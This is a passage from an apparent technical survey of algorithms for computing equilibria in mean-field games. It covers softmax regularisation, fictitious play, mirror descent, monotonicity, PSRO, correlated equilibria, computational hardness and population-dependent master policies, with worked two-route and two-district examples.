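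*Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of test problems for stationary games and concludes that no interesting game with finitely many states and actions is contractive. Such a game has only finitely many deterministic policies, so when the population distribution changes, a unique best response either stays the same or jumps. The contractive game in the suite has two states and penalises switching so heavily that agents do best to stay where they are, whatever the others do.

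### Softer responses

One way to remove the jump is for an agent to take action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), instead of always taking the best action. This rule is called the softmax, and τ is called the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost uniformly, and as τ approaches zero the rule approaches a best response. An agent would choose the same probabilities if it received a bonus equal to τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random the policy is, so the technique is known as entropy regularisation.

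In the two-route game, A's reward exceeds B's by 2 − 3p, so the softmax sends a share

1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 3p)/τ))

of the drivers to A. At τ = 1, starting from an even split, the share goes to 0.62, then 0.53, 0.60 and 0.55, and settles at about 0.571. The slope of the formula is never more than 3/4 in absolute value, so each round is a contraction.

However, the loop has settled on the wrong answer. At the true equilibrium the two routes give equal rewards, and a softmax agent facing equal rewards picks each with probability 1/2. To get more than half the drivers onto A, A has to be strictly better. At p = 0.571 it is better by about 0.29, so drivers on B would gain by switching, and exploitability is about 0.12. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but brings back the cycling:

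| Temperature τ | Fixed point p | Exploitability there | What the softmax loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | converges |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | swings between 15% and 96% on A |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.02 | swings between almost 0% and almost 100% |

Damping the updates can help. The new distribution becomes an average, with weight α on the latest response and 1 − α on the old distribution. Guo and Laurière calculate how small α has to be in a congestion game with two actions. By the same calculation, any α below about 0.23 restores the contraction in the two-route game at τ = 0.1. The damped loop then reaches p = 0.65, where exploitability is only 0.02.

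Damping works here because the loop overshoots. When too many drivers take A, the next response sends too few. Damping can't stabilise an equilibrium if agents respond to a small deviation by making it larger. In the game with two bars, where agents like company, an even split is an equilibrium, but if slightly more than half the people are in one bar, the best response is for everyone to go there. With a softmax at any temperature below 1/2, the even split is unstable however small α is. The loop drifts towards one of the crowded outcomes, and the starting point determines which.

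According to Yardim and colleagues, the convergence guarantees for stationary games that rely on contraction all require heavy regularisation, which introduces a bias that more computation doesn't remove. Some of these guarantees also assume that the population settles down under every fixed policy. The algorithms are fast, but they solve a modified game in which agents get extra reward for acting randomly.

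### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 for ordinary games, agents still compute exact best responses, but each round they respond to the average of all the distributions so far instead of only the latest one. This amounts to damping with a weight that shrinks over time, since the k-th response gets a weight of 1/(k + 1) when it enters the average.

In the two-route game, suppose the population again starts from an even split. Everyone picks A, so the average share on A rises to (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75. This is above 2/3, so everyone picks B and the average falls to 0.5. It then goes to 0.625, 0.7, 0.583, 0.643 and so on. The response in each round is still "everyone takes A" or "everyone takes B", but each new round moves the average less. After k rounds the average is within about 1/k of 2/3. With a fixed α, the average would keep hovering around 2/3 at a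 distance of order α.

Fictitious play outputs the average of its past responses, not the last one. To turn this average into a policy in a game with several states, the program has to weight each past policy at each state by how many agents it brought there. Suppose two policies were each used half the time. One brings 90% of the population to a junction and sends them left, while the other brings 10% there and sends them right. The averaged policy then goes left with probability 0.9. If the population affects transitions, the averaged policy may not reproduce the averaged flow exactly, so Guo and Laurière treat the flow as the main output.

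Fictitious play requires computing a full best response in every round. It also requires storing the averages alongside the latest response, which becomes difficult in very large games.

### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent never computes a best response. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the flow that the current policy generates.
2. Compute the Q-function of the current policy against that flow, assuming that the agent keeps using the same policy afterwards.
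3. Multiply these values by a step size α and add them to a running total for each time, state and action.
4. Choose the next policy by applying the softmax to the totals.

The method uses a softmax but doesn't have the bias of entropy regularisation. In the two-route game, the difference between the two totals grows by α(2 − 3p) per round, so it stops changing only at the equilibrium, p = 2/3. Because the totals accumulate past rewards, they can keep the population unevenly split even when the current rewards are equal. With α = 1 and a temperature of 1, the share on A goes from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.653, 0.662 and 0.665, and the error shrinks to about a third of its size each round.

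The step size α must not be too large, though. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the error by about 1 − 2α/3. If α is above 3, this factor is below −1 and the method overshoots by more each time. The largest safe step depends on how strongly crowding affects rewards, which the user may not know in advance.

In *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent*, Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2022) used the method on far larger games than anyone had solved before. They also proved that a continuous version, with infinitely small steps, converges if the game is monotone.

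### Monotone games

A game is monotone, in the sense that Lasry and Lions introduced, if agents are better off avoiding the crowd. Formally, the transition probabilities must not depend on the population. And for any two joint distributions ν and ν′ over states and actions, the rewards must satisfy

Σ (r(s, a, ν) − r(s, a, ν′)) (ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. On average, state-action pairs that attract more people become less rewarding. The game is strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever ν and ν′ differ. In the two-route game, the sum for two splits p and p′ is −3(p − p′)², so the game is strictly monotone. In the game with two bars it is +2(p − p′)².

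A strictly monotone game has only one equilibrium flow. Suppose there were two. An agent in the first population couldn't gain by adopting the second population's policy, and an agent in the second couldn't gain by adopting the first's. Adding these two inequalities shows that the expressions above, summed over time, must total at least zero. But strict monotonicity makes that sum negative, so there can't be two different flows.

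Perolat and colleagues use a similar argument to show that mirror descent converges. They measure the distance between the current policy and the equilibrium policy, giving more weight to states that the equilibrium population visits often. This distance changes at a rate equal to the sum of two terms. The first is the current policy's reward against the equilibrium flow minus the equilibrium policy's reward against the same flow, which can't be positive because the equilibrium policy is a best response to that flow. The second is the monotonicity expression summed over time, which also can't be positive. The distance therefore keeps falling until the policy reaches an equilibrium.

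The proof gives no convergence rate, and Perolat and colleagues doubt that a general one exists. For fictitious play in monotone games, Yardim and colleagues list a continuous-time rate, with exploitability falling in proportion to 1/t. Both results are for continuous-time learning, but programs take discrete steps. Guo and Laurière caution that discrete mirror descent needs its own analysis, with conditions on the step size.

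Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that the plain best-response loop converges. The loop cycles in the two-route game, even though that game is strictly monotone. The condition also excludes the taxi fleet and epidemics, because in both the population affects how agents move.

Another helpful structure is a potential, a single function of the distribution whose derivatives are the agents' rewards. For the two-route game it is −p²/2 − (1 − p)², and maximising it gives p = 2/3. If the potential is concave, a standard optimisation method finds an equilibrium with exploitability ε in on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The two-bar game also has a potential, (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, but it is convex. Its maxima are the two crowded equilibria, and its minimum is the even split.

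### Building up a set of policies

Another approach works with a short list of policies and adds to it when necessary. Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, adapted it from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method for games with few players. Mean-field PSRO starts with any deterministic policy and then repeats two steps. It finds a mix of the listed policies from which no agent would gain by switching to another policy on the list. Then it computes a best response, chosen from all policies, to the population this mix produces, and adds that response to the list. If the best response is already on the list, the mix is an equilibrium of the full game.

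In the two-route game, the method starts with the list {A}. When everyone takes A, the best response is B, so the list becomes {A, B}. The stable mix is now two thirds on A and one third on B. Both routes are best responses to this mix and both are on the list, so the method stops.

Finding the stable mix is harder in a mean-field game than in an ordinary game. In a two-player game, the payoff against an opponent who mixes two strategies is the weighted average of the payoffs against each one, so a table of payoffs is enough. This averaging fails in a mean-field game. Suppose a party gives each guest a reward of x(1 − x), where x is the share of the population that attends. The reward is 0 if everyone goes and 0 if nobody does. Averaging these gives 0 when half the population attends, but the true reward is 1/4. Muller and colleagues therefore search over mixes directly, using general-purpose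 optimisers to minimise the incentive to switch.

The theorem guarantees that the method ends at an equilibrium, without assuming monotonicity. But the proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite, and with ten states, three actions and twenty steps there are 3²⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁵. It also assumes that every search for a stable mix succeeds, although the search may have many local optima. In practice, the hope is that a short list of policies is enough.

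### Correlated equilibria

An equilibrium is easier to learn if a mediator coordinates the population. The mediator, such as a navigation app, draws a mix of policies at random, then recommends each agent a policy drawn from that mix. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by committing to a fixed policy before seeing its recommendation. Every mean-field equilibrium is a special case of both, in which the mediator always draws the same mix.

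Coordination can make everyone better off. In the game with two bars, a mediator can flip one coin to choose a bar and send the whole population there. Each agent then gets 1 and has no reason to disobey, whereas an even split gives each agent only 1/2.

Muller and colleagues find these equilibria with no-regret learning. An algorithm's regret is the difference between the reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight and the reward the algorithm received. Standard algorithms keep the total regret after T rounds to order √T, so the average regret falls as 1/√T. Each round, the algorithm proposes a mix of policies, the whole population uses it, and the algorithm receives the reward each policy would have earned. A mediator that picks a past round at random and recommends that round's mix then gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, because the most an agent could gain by ignoring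 the mediator is the average regret.

This works without monotonicity because the population is fixed within each round, and an agent's reward against a fixed population is linear in its own mix. The rounds don't have to converge to a single distribution. The plain best-response loop still fails, because its cycle isn't even a coarse correlated equilibrium. If a mediator sent all drivers to A or all drivers to B with equal probability, a driver who obeyed would average −3/2, while one who always took A would average −1/2.

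A game can have many coarse correlated equilibria, some much worse for the population than others. *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) combines linear programming with no-regret learning to search for the best one. All of these equilibria require a mediator who can communicate with every player, so they suit commuters with a navigation app better than rival traders.

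### Experiments

The largest games in Perolat and colleagues' experiments show how far exact tables can go. They count a position at each time step as a separate state, so their state counts correspond to H·|S|. The evacuation of a twenty-storey building had 8 billion states and 56 billion state-action pairs, and needed 0.21 terabytes of memory with mirror descent and 0.42 with fictitious play. A crowd game with common noise had 273 billion states, but that count includes the possible histories of the noise, so it lies outside the standard case. They reported that mirror descent converged much faster than fictitious play.

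Experimental results from 2026 are more mixed. Guo and Laurière compared seven types of algorithm on a concert room, modelled as a 15 × 15 grid over about twenty steps, and on a smaller maze. Agents were rewarded for reaching certain places and penalised for being in crowds. In half of the runs, a random extra move followed an agent's own move with probability 1/2. Each algorithm ran for 1,000 rounds. The table lists the lowest exploitability in each setting.

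| Game | Weight on crowding | Random moves | Best method | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert room | 1 | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.0077 |
| Concert room | 1 | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.00075 |
| Concert room | 10 | no | fictitious play with softmax | 0.53 |
| Concert room | 10 | yes | fictitious play | 0.17 |
| Maze | 1 | no | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Maze | 1 | yes | mirror descent, step 0.1 | 0.000095 |

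In the concert room with a crowding weight of 1, an agent's total reward is more than 200 in absolute value, so an exploitability of 0.0077 is negligible. The plain loop and its softmax version kept oscillating at high exploitability. With a crowding weight of 10, mirror descent failed at the same step size of 0.1, but a step size of 0.01 brought exploitability down to 0.66 without random moves and 0.48 with them. The failure at 0.1 is the same overshooting as in the two-route game, on a larger scale. Random moves probably help because they spread the population out and make the flow less sensitive to small changes in policy.

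Magnino and colleagues tested stationary games, including randomly generated ones in which the population affects both rewards and transitions. On games with 400 states and six actions, fictitious play, the plain loop and several of their variants reached an average exploitability below 0.001 in about three to five minutes on one graphics processor. Mirror descent did badly on the random games. On one set with 25 states, its average exploitability was 1.44, compared with 0.0026 for fictitious play and 0.00095 for the plain loop. But it often did very well on the hand-built games, especially cyclic ones such as rock-paper-scissors. They conclude that fictitious play is robust even where no theorem covers it, and that mirror descent needs careful tuning.

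The plain loop's success on random games is weak evidence that it works well in general. When each state's effect on the others is random, many of the effects may cancel out in a large game, so that the population matters little. On one set of random games with only five states, the plain loop did worse than fictitious play, with an average exploitability of 1.65 compared with 0.62. Magnino and colleagues recommend running the plain loop first as a check. If it solves a game within a few rounds, that game is a poor test of more elaborate methods.

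Guo and Laurière also measured how much time the mean-field approximation saves. On a small road network, twenty rounds of a standard algorithm for the game with 50 separate drivers took about 120 seconds, while twenty rounds of mirror descent on the mean-field version took 0.076 seconds. The standard algorithm's time grew steeply with the number of drivers and mirror descent's stayed roughly constant. (They matched the number of rounds and not the accuracy, so the ratio of about 1,600 is only a rough guide.)

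For games without contraction or monotonicity, Guo and Laurière describe how to turn the search for an equilibrium into a minimisation problem. The objective adds up penalties for a flow that violates the flow equation, values that violate backward induction, and agents who choose suboptimal actions. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium. On an epidemic model with 50 steps, a standard optimiser minimising this objective was the only method to cut exploitability below 1% of its initial value within the time allowed.

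The objective is generally not convex, so an optimiser can get stuck at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Convergence is guaranteed only from a starting point close enough to an equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the starting point also affects which one the optimiser finds. In a game with at least three equilibria, 65% to 75% of runs that started very near a particular equilibrium ended closest to it. For runs that started further away, the figure was 25% to 45%.

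### Why some games are intractable

Better algorithms probably can't remove the need for special structure. Yardim and colleagues prove that without it, both stationary and finite-horizon games are PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, involves a network of one-way links. Each node has at most one link in and at most one link out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. There must be one, since the given path has to stop somewhere. But a short program that takes 100-bit inputs can describe the links among 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, far too many to follow one by one.

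A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would solve all of them quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In this sense, a mean-field game can be as hard to solve as the N-player game it was meant to simplify.

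For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues show that finding a distribution that the flow equation leaves unchanged can be PPAD-complete even when the policy is fixed. Their proof encodes a circuit as a population. Each gate has its own state, and the share of agents in that state represents the gate's output. Agents move from a central state to the gate states, with probabilities that depend on the shares in the states representing each gate's inputs, and then return. A stable distribution would provide values that satisfy every gate at once, which are hard to find because the circuit may contain loops. The construction requires transition probabilities that depend on the population. If they don't, the stable distribution is the solution of a system of linear equations.

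For finite-horizon games, the result holds even with only two steps and transitions that don't depend on the population. The flow is then trivial to compute, so the difficulty comes entirely from the agents' incentives. One version of the proof embeds an arbitrary two-player game. Half the population starts as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first step, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's strategies. In the second, it receives the expected payoff of that strategy against the choices of the other half. An equilibrium of this mean-field game would give an equilibrium of the two-player game.

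The rewards in this version are linear in the distribution, which is about as simple as an interaction can be. But the theorem for linear rewards covers only algorithms that must be efficient at any requested accuracy ε, so it does not rule out a method whose running time grows polynomially with 1/ε. With more complicated rewards, the problem is PPAD-complete even if the required accuracy is a fixed constant divided by the number of states.

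Games whose transitions do not depend on the population are also the ones in which a finite population follows the mean-field forecast most closely. A mean-field game can therefore approximate a finite population very well and still be intractable, or be easy to solve but approximate one badly.

These are worst-case results about families of games with more and more states, so they don't imply that a particular traffic model is hard to solve. They also don't apply to strictly monotone games with a finite horizon. But they explain why each of the general-purpose methods above has a limitation. Mean-field PSRO needs to solve a difficult subproblem, the minimisation approach can get stuck, and entropy regularisation solves an altered game.

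### Samples and computation

Yardim and colleagues assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are fully known, so the difficulty they identify comes from computation rather than a lack of data. A learner that doesn't know the model must also gather samples, but the number it needs can be modest even when the computation is intractable.

If the population doesn't affect transitions, the ten-state game has 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 transition probabilities, and estimating each to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. If the population does affect them, the learner has to estimate them as functions of the population distribution, which is feasible when the functions have a simple form. In an epidemic where the chance of infection is proportional to the share of infected people, one unknown constant may be enough. Once the estimates are good, finding an equilibrium of the estimated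 game requires only computation. Yardim and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jiawei Huang, Batuhan Yardim and Niao He that analyses the number of samples needed in very general finite-horizon games, but with an algorithm that is intractable in general.

When contraction and regularisation make the computation easy, the number of samples needed still depends heavily on the algorithm. Yardim and colleagues list one method for stationary games that needs on the order of ε^(−4|A|) samples to reach an error of ε, where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many samples. A later method, which learns from a single continuous run of experience, needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Both errors are measured from the regularised solution, so more data does not remove the bias that regularisation introduces.

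A learner can also estimate best responses by trial and error, without a model. Magnino and colleagues did this within fictitious play, using two standard deep reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and DQN. They tested both on a game with seven positions along a beach, where agents want to be near a bar in the middle but dislike crowds. Both methods ended with about the same exploitability as exact best responses, although they behaved differently earlier in the run.

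## When must a policy read the whole distribution?

The methods in the previous section rely on a flow known in advance, so an agent never has to observe the distribution. Laurière and colleagues note that most research on learning in mean-field games makes this simplification.

A policy that depends only on time and the agent's own state stops working when time no longer determines the population distribution. This can happen when the starting distribution is unknown, when common noise, a large player or a rival coalition shifts the distribution, or when the forecast is wrong. The agent then needs a population-dependent policy, π(a|s, μ), which takes both the agent's own state s and the current distribution μ as inputs.

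### An unknown start

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, and a planner wants half the population in each. District A starts with either 90% or 10% of the people, with equal probability. Anyone can move in a single step, but the planner wants as few moves as possible.

A policy that is blind to the distribution consists of two numbers: the probability p that a resident of A moves and the probability q that a resident of B moves. If A starts with a share x of the population, its next share is

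x(1 − p) + (1 − x)q.

This must equal 1/2 for both x = 0.9 and x = 0.1, and the only solution is p = q = 1/2. So half the population moves, whichever district is crowded. If A is crowded, 45% of the population leaves A and 5% leaves B, and the people leaving B offset an equal number leaving A.

A policy that reads the distribution avoids this waste. At x = 0.9 it tells residents of A to move with probability 4/9 and residents of B to stay, so 40% of the population moves. At x = 0.1 it does the reverse. No policy can do better, since A's share has to change by 40 percentage points. (The blind planner could save some moves by accepting an uneven result. With p = q = 4/9, about 44% of the population moves and the crowded district keeps about 54%.)

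The same problem arises in games. Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies*, warn that an evacuation plan computed for one starting distribution could cause unforeseen congestion if people start somewhere else. They also describe agents who want to spread out evenly along a line. An agent in the middle should move toward the less crowded side, so it can't choose a direction from its own position alone.

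### Common noise

Common noise makes the distribution unpredictable even from a known start. A storm that closes the airport affects every taxi in the fleet, so adding more taxis doesn't average it out. Given a particular sequence of shocks, the agents are still nearly independent and a large population still follows a definite path. But nobody knows the sequence in advance, so μₜ is random.

*Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games* (Hu and Laurière, 2023) illustrates this with a model of banks that borrow from and lend to one another while a common shock hits all their reserves. At equilibrium, each bank adjusts its reserves in proportion to the gap between them and the current average. That average equals its starting value plus the accumulated common shocks, so a bank that knew only the date and its own reserves couldn't work out the gap.

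Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, compared blind and population-dependent policies in three games with common noise: a choice between two crowded options, a beach with a bar, and a town with two night clubs. In each game they computed an approximate equilibrium policy that reads the distribution, then trained one policy of each kind to imitate it. The population-dependent imitator did better at every setting they tried, although its advantage in reward was less clear in the night-club game. The blind imitator reproduced roughly the average of the original policy's actions across distributions. These results are good evidence that the equilibrium depends on the distribution, but weaker evidence about how much reward a blind agent must lose, because a blind policy trained to maximise reward rather than to imitate might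 have done better.

Common noise requires a policy to read the population distribution only if the noise changes that distribution. Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States*, model a large number of schedulers that send jobs to a few servers. The length of each server's queue varies randomly and affects every scheduler. A scheduler's own state is the set of queues it can reach, and the model redraws this set at every step from a fixed distribution. The distribution of schedulers' states therefore never changes, so the policy needs only the queue lengths and the scheduler's own state.

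Forecasts can also be wrong without common noise, because the real population is finite or the modeller has misjudged a transition probability. In the six-state game described earlier, an agent that reads the distribution can notice when the population has collapsed onto one side and switch to A, which then gives a far higher reward.

### Large players and rival coalitions

A major player is a large player that affects all the small agents directly and responds to their distribution. Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games*, study games with one such player, for example a government during an epidemic. The small agents' current distribution and the major player's state and action exactly determine the small agents' next distribution. But the major player's state and action are random, so from a small agent's point of view the distribution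 is random too. Common noise is the special case in which the major player has no actions to choose.

An equilibrium now has to solve two decision problems at once. A small agent's policy depends on its own state, the major player's state and the distribution, while the major player's policy depends on its own state and the distribution. Each must be a best response when everyone else's policy stays fixed. A small agent can ignore the effect of its own deviation on the population, but the major player can't, because its deviation would put the population on a different path. To judge whether to deviate, the major player has to know how the small agents would behave on that path. If their policy depended only on time and their own state, it would not take the change of path into account.

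In the epidemic game, the small agents decide whether to take costly precautions, and the government can encourage them. Cui and colleagues found that people take precautions while the infected share is above a threshold and stop once it falls below. The government intervenes in the season of low infectivity, while in the season of high infectivity the danger alone makes people careful. They also proved that an equilibrium of the infinite game is an approximate equilibrium of the finite one, with an error of order 1/√N, but they say it is difficult to establish whether an equilibrium exists when policies depend on a random distribution.

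Rival coalitions create a similar problem. If two taxi companies each direct a large fleet, each company plans for its own drivers and competes with the other. Carmona and Laurière put such games between planners in a separate category, mean-field type games, in which every planner accounts for how its own policy changes the population distributions. With ten locations, each fleet's distribution has nine free numbers, so a company that responds to both distributions has to read eighteen.

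### The lifted decision process

The planner's problem is the easiest starting point for computing a population-dependent policy because it has a single objective. At each step the planner observes the population distribution μ and chooses a decision rule h, where h(a|s) is the probability that an agent in state s takes action a. The planner can broadcast h to everyone, and each agent needs only the action probabilities for its own state.

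The rule has to allow mixed actions. In the two-district example, if everyone in a district had to do the same thing, A's share would start at 90% and could only become 0%, 10%, 90% or 100%, not 50%.

Given μ and h, the flow equation gives the next distribution, written Φ(μ, h). The average reward across the population is

r(μ, h) = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) h(a|s) r(s, a, μ).

Individual agents no longer appear in the problem. The planner maximises r(μ₀, h₀) + γ r(μ₁, h₁) + γ² r(μ₂, h₂) + …, where μₜ₊₁ = Φ(μₜ, hₜ). This is an ordinary decision process, except that its state is a distribution and its action is a rule. Researchers call it "lifted" because it replaces individual states with distributions over them. Without common noise, it is deterministic.

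Let Q(μ, h) be the highest total the planner can achieve by using h now and choosing optimally afterwards. The first term of the total is r(μ, h). The remaining terms are γ times another total of the same form, starting from the distribution Φ(μ, h), and the best the planner can do from there is the maximum of Q over the next rule h′. So

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h), h′).

This is the Bellman equation of the lifted process. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning* that it holds and that, if rewards are bounded, it has exactly one bounded solution. Applying the right-hand side to two candidate solutions multiplies the difference between them by at most γ, so the contraction argument from the previous section applies. A planner who picks the maximising rule at every distribution therefore acts optimally.

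To apply the equation to the two districts, suppose that at each step the planner loses the distance of A's share from 1/2 plus the share of people who move, and that γ = 0.9. If the planner moves 40% of the population at x = 0.9, it loses 0.4 for the uneven split, 0.4 for the moves, and nothing after that, so Q = −0.8. If it waits one step before moving them, it loses 0.4 now and 0.8 at the next step, so Q = −0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −1.12. It should therefore move them at once.

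With common noise, the next distribution also depends on a shock ε. The planner doesn't know ε when it chooses h, but it will see the resulting distribution before it chooses h′, so the equation becomes

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ E[ max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h, ε), h′) ].

Carmona and Laurière show for this version that, under continuity and compactness conditions, some optimal policy always picks the same rule at the same distribution, so the planner gains nothing by choosing among rules at random. The planner may still choose at random while learning, to explore. That randomness doesn't average out either, because the whole population receives the same rule.

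### Why less than the full distribution isn't enough

With ten states and three actions, the lifted Q-function takes nine free numbers for μ and twenty for h as input. A simpler option is to keep the ordinary table Q(s, a), which has thirty entries, and let the population affect it only through the observed rewards.

Gu and colleagues tried this on a two-state problem in which an agent can stay or try to switch, and part of its reward depends on how the population is split between the states. They ran ordinary Q-learning for 10,000 steps from three starting distributions.

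| Share starting in state 0 | State 0, stay | State 0, switch | State 1, stay | State 1, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.41 | −4.41 | −3.24 | −3.58 |
| 50% | −4.56 | −4.36 | −3.45 | −3.45 |
| 99% | −4.87 | −4.69 | −3.78 | −3.78 |

The values in the table depend on where the population started, and so does which action looks best. In state 1, staying looks clearly better after the first start, while the actions look equally good after the other two starts. The table has no correct values to converge to, because the same action in the same state leads to different rewards under different distributions.

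Dynamic programming works only if the current state and action are enough to predict both the reward and the next state. An agent's own state is not enough, and neither are most summaries of the population. Suppose a planner tracks only people's average position on a street with three blocks. The average is 2 if half the people are in block 1 and half in block 3, and also if everyone is in block 2. If the planner then moves everyone in block 3 to block 2, the average falls to 1.5 in the first case and stays at 2 in the second. The planner can't write a Bellman equation for the average alone, because the average and the action don't determine the next average.

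The full distribution passes the test, since Φ(μ, h) and r(μ, h) depend on nothing else. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes distributions over states and actions as the smallest space on which dynamic programming holds. That claim concerns the general problem, and particular models can need much less. In the banking model, the average is enough. If the population affects neither rewards nor transitions, the lifted Q-function is the average of the ordinary one, Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) h(a|s) Q(s, a), so the small table contains everything the planner needs.

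### The master equation

The counterpart for games is the master equation, which Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in lectures at the Collège de France. Its unknown is V(s, μ), the value to an individual agent of being in state s when the population distribution is μ and everyone plays an equilibrium from then on. In discrete time it reads

V(s, μ) = maxₐ [ r(s, a, μ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a, μ) V(s′, μ′) ], with μ′ = Φ(μ, π(μ)).

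Here π(μ) is the population's decision rule at μ, and it may give positive probability only to actions that achieve the maximum. The agent takes μ′ as given when it chooses a, but μ′ must be the distribution that results when everyone chooses this way. The fixed-point condition from the definition of equilibrium must therefore hold at every distribution, not only along one path.

Perrin and colleagues call a policy that solves this problem a master policy. It generates an equilibrium from any starting distribution. They proved that a master policy exists if every starting distribution has an equilibrium and only one equilibrium flow, as a monotonicity condition can guarantee. Uniqueness matters because a master policy prescribes a single continuation at each distribution. If two equilibria pass through the same μ and then separate, the policy may prescribe one continuation to agents who reached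 μ expecting the other.

The planner and the agents can read the same distribution and still respond differently. In the two districts, suppose that moving costs an agent 0.4, and that after the moves each agent also pays a cost equal to the share of the population in its district. District A starts with 90%. If its new share is x, the average cost is

x² + (1 − x)² + 0.4(0.9 − x),

which is lowest at x = 0.6, so the planner moves 30% of the population. Selfish agents keep leaving A only until staying costs the same as moving, so that x = (1 − x) + 0.4. This gives x = 0.7, and only 20% move. The average cost is 0.66 at the equilibrium and 0.64 under the planner. Someone who leaves A relieves everyone who stays, but a selfish agent doesn't count that benefit. Written as policies that work from any start, the planner acts whenever a district holds more than 60% of the population, while the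 agents act only above 70%.

The planner's Q-function must take the whole rule h as an input. In a game, one agent's action doesn't affect μ′, so the Q-function needs only s, a and μ as inputs, which gives thirty entries at each distribution in the example with ten states and three actions. However, the planner's equation is a contraction with one bounded solution, and the game's equation generally isn't, because changing π changes μ′.

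Potential games are an exception. In *Master Equations for Finite State Mean Field Games with Nonlinear Activations*, Gao, Li and Liu (2023) derive the master equation for these games by differentiating the equation for a single value function of the whole population. Methods from the control problem can then be applied to the game. They explain that no such population-wide equation is available for general games.

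A master policy is also harder to learn than a policy for one known path. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) lists two difficulties among the main challenges: the policy's input may be a high-dimensional vector, and the policy has to perform well on any distribution, including those not seen in training.

### Following the shocks instead

If common noise is the only source of uncertainty, a policy can take the history of shocks as its input instead of the distribution μ. This works because, given the starting distribution and the population's policy, the first shock determines μ₁, the first two determine μ₂, and so on. The possible histories form a tree that branches at every step, and each branch has one flow of distributions.

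This restores much of the standard case. If the shocks take finitely many values, the tree is finite, and the methods from the previous section can run on it without a grid over distributions. In their work on major players, Cui and colleagues used histories to prove that continuous-time fictitious play converges, with total exploitability falling in proportion to 1/t. The proof requires monotonicity and several other restrictions, including that the major player's actions don't affect how the small agents move.

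However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Two shock values over 20 steps give 2²⁰, or about a million, histories. An agent that acts at each step needs a set of Q-values for every possible history up to that step, which is also about a million sets in total. With ten states and three actions, that makes about 31 million entries, compared with 600 if the Q-values don't depend on the history. Over 40 steps there are about 10¹² histories. For this reason, Cui and colleagues switched from histories to the distribution in their experiments.

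When shocks can take many values, the tree becomes too large to use almost immediately. In Lambrecht and Laurière's beach game, a shock can shift the people at each of 20 positions by a different amount, with 11 possible shifts per position. That gives 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, possible shocks in a single step, and the game lasts 50 steps.

A history of shocks is also a less robust input than the distribution. It gives the right μ only if the agents observe every shock, know the starting distribution and have all followed the expected policy. If a tenth of the drivers ignore their instructions, the distribution changes even though the history of storms stays the same.

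The tree is often wasteful too, because different histories can lead to the same distribution. Suppose a shock at every step resets district A's share to either 90% or 10%. After 20 steps there are about a million histories but only two distributions, so a policy that reads μ has only two cases to handle. But if the only shock is a storm that strikes at most once in 20 steps, there are 21 histories, and the tree is far smaller than a grid over distributions, whose size grows exponentially with the number of individual states.

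## Why does a grid over distributions grow exponentially?

A master policy or a lifted Q-function takes the population distribution μ as an input, so it needs an output for every point of the simplex, the set of all possible distributions. To store these outputs in a table, the programmer picks a finite grid of distributions, keeps values only for those, and rounds any other distribution to the nearest one. This works well for two or three individual states. But for a hundred states, a regular grid whose rounding never puts more than 5% of the population in the wrong state has more points than the observable universe has atoms.

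### Three meanings of "dimension"

Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality, the same name they give to the problem that mean-field games were invented to solve. "Dimension" can mean the number of agents N, the number of individual states |S|, or the dimension d of a continuous individual state, such as a position in the plane (d = 2).

In a mean-field model, the complexity of learning does not depend on the number of agents, N. For example, the mean-field Q-learning method that Gu and colleagues developed has the same complexity for a hundred agents as for a million.

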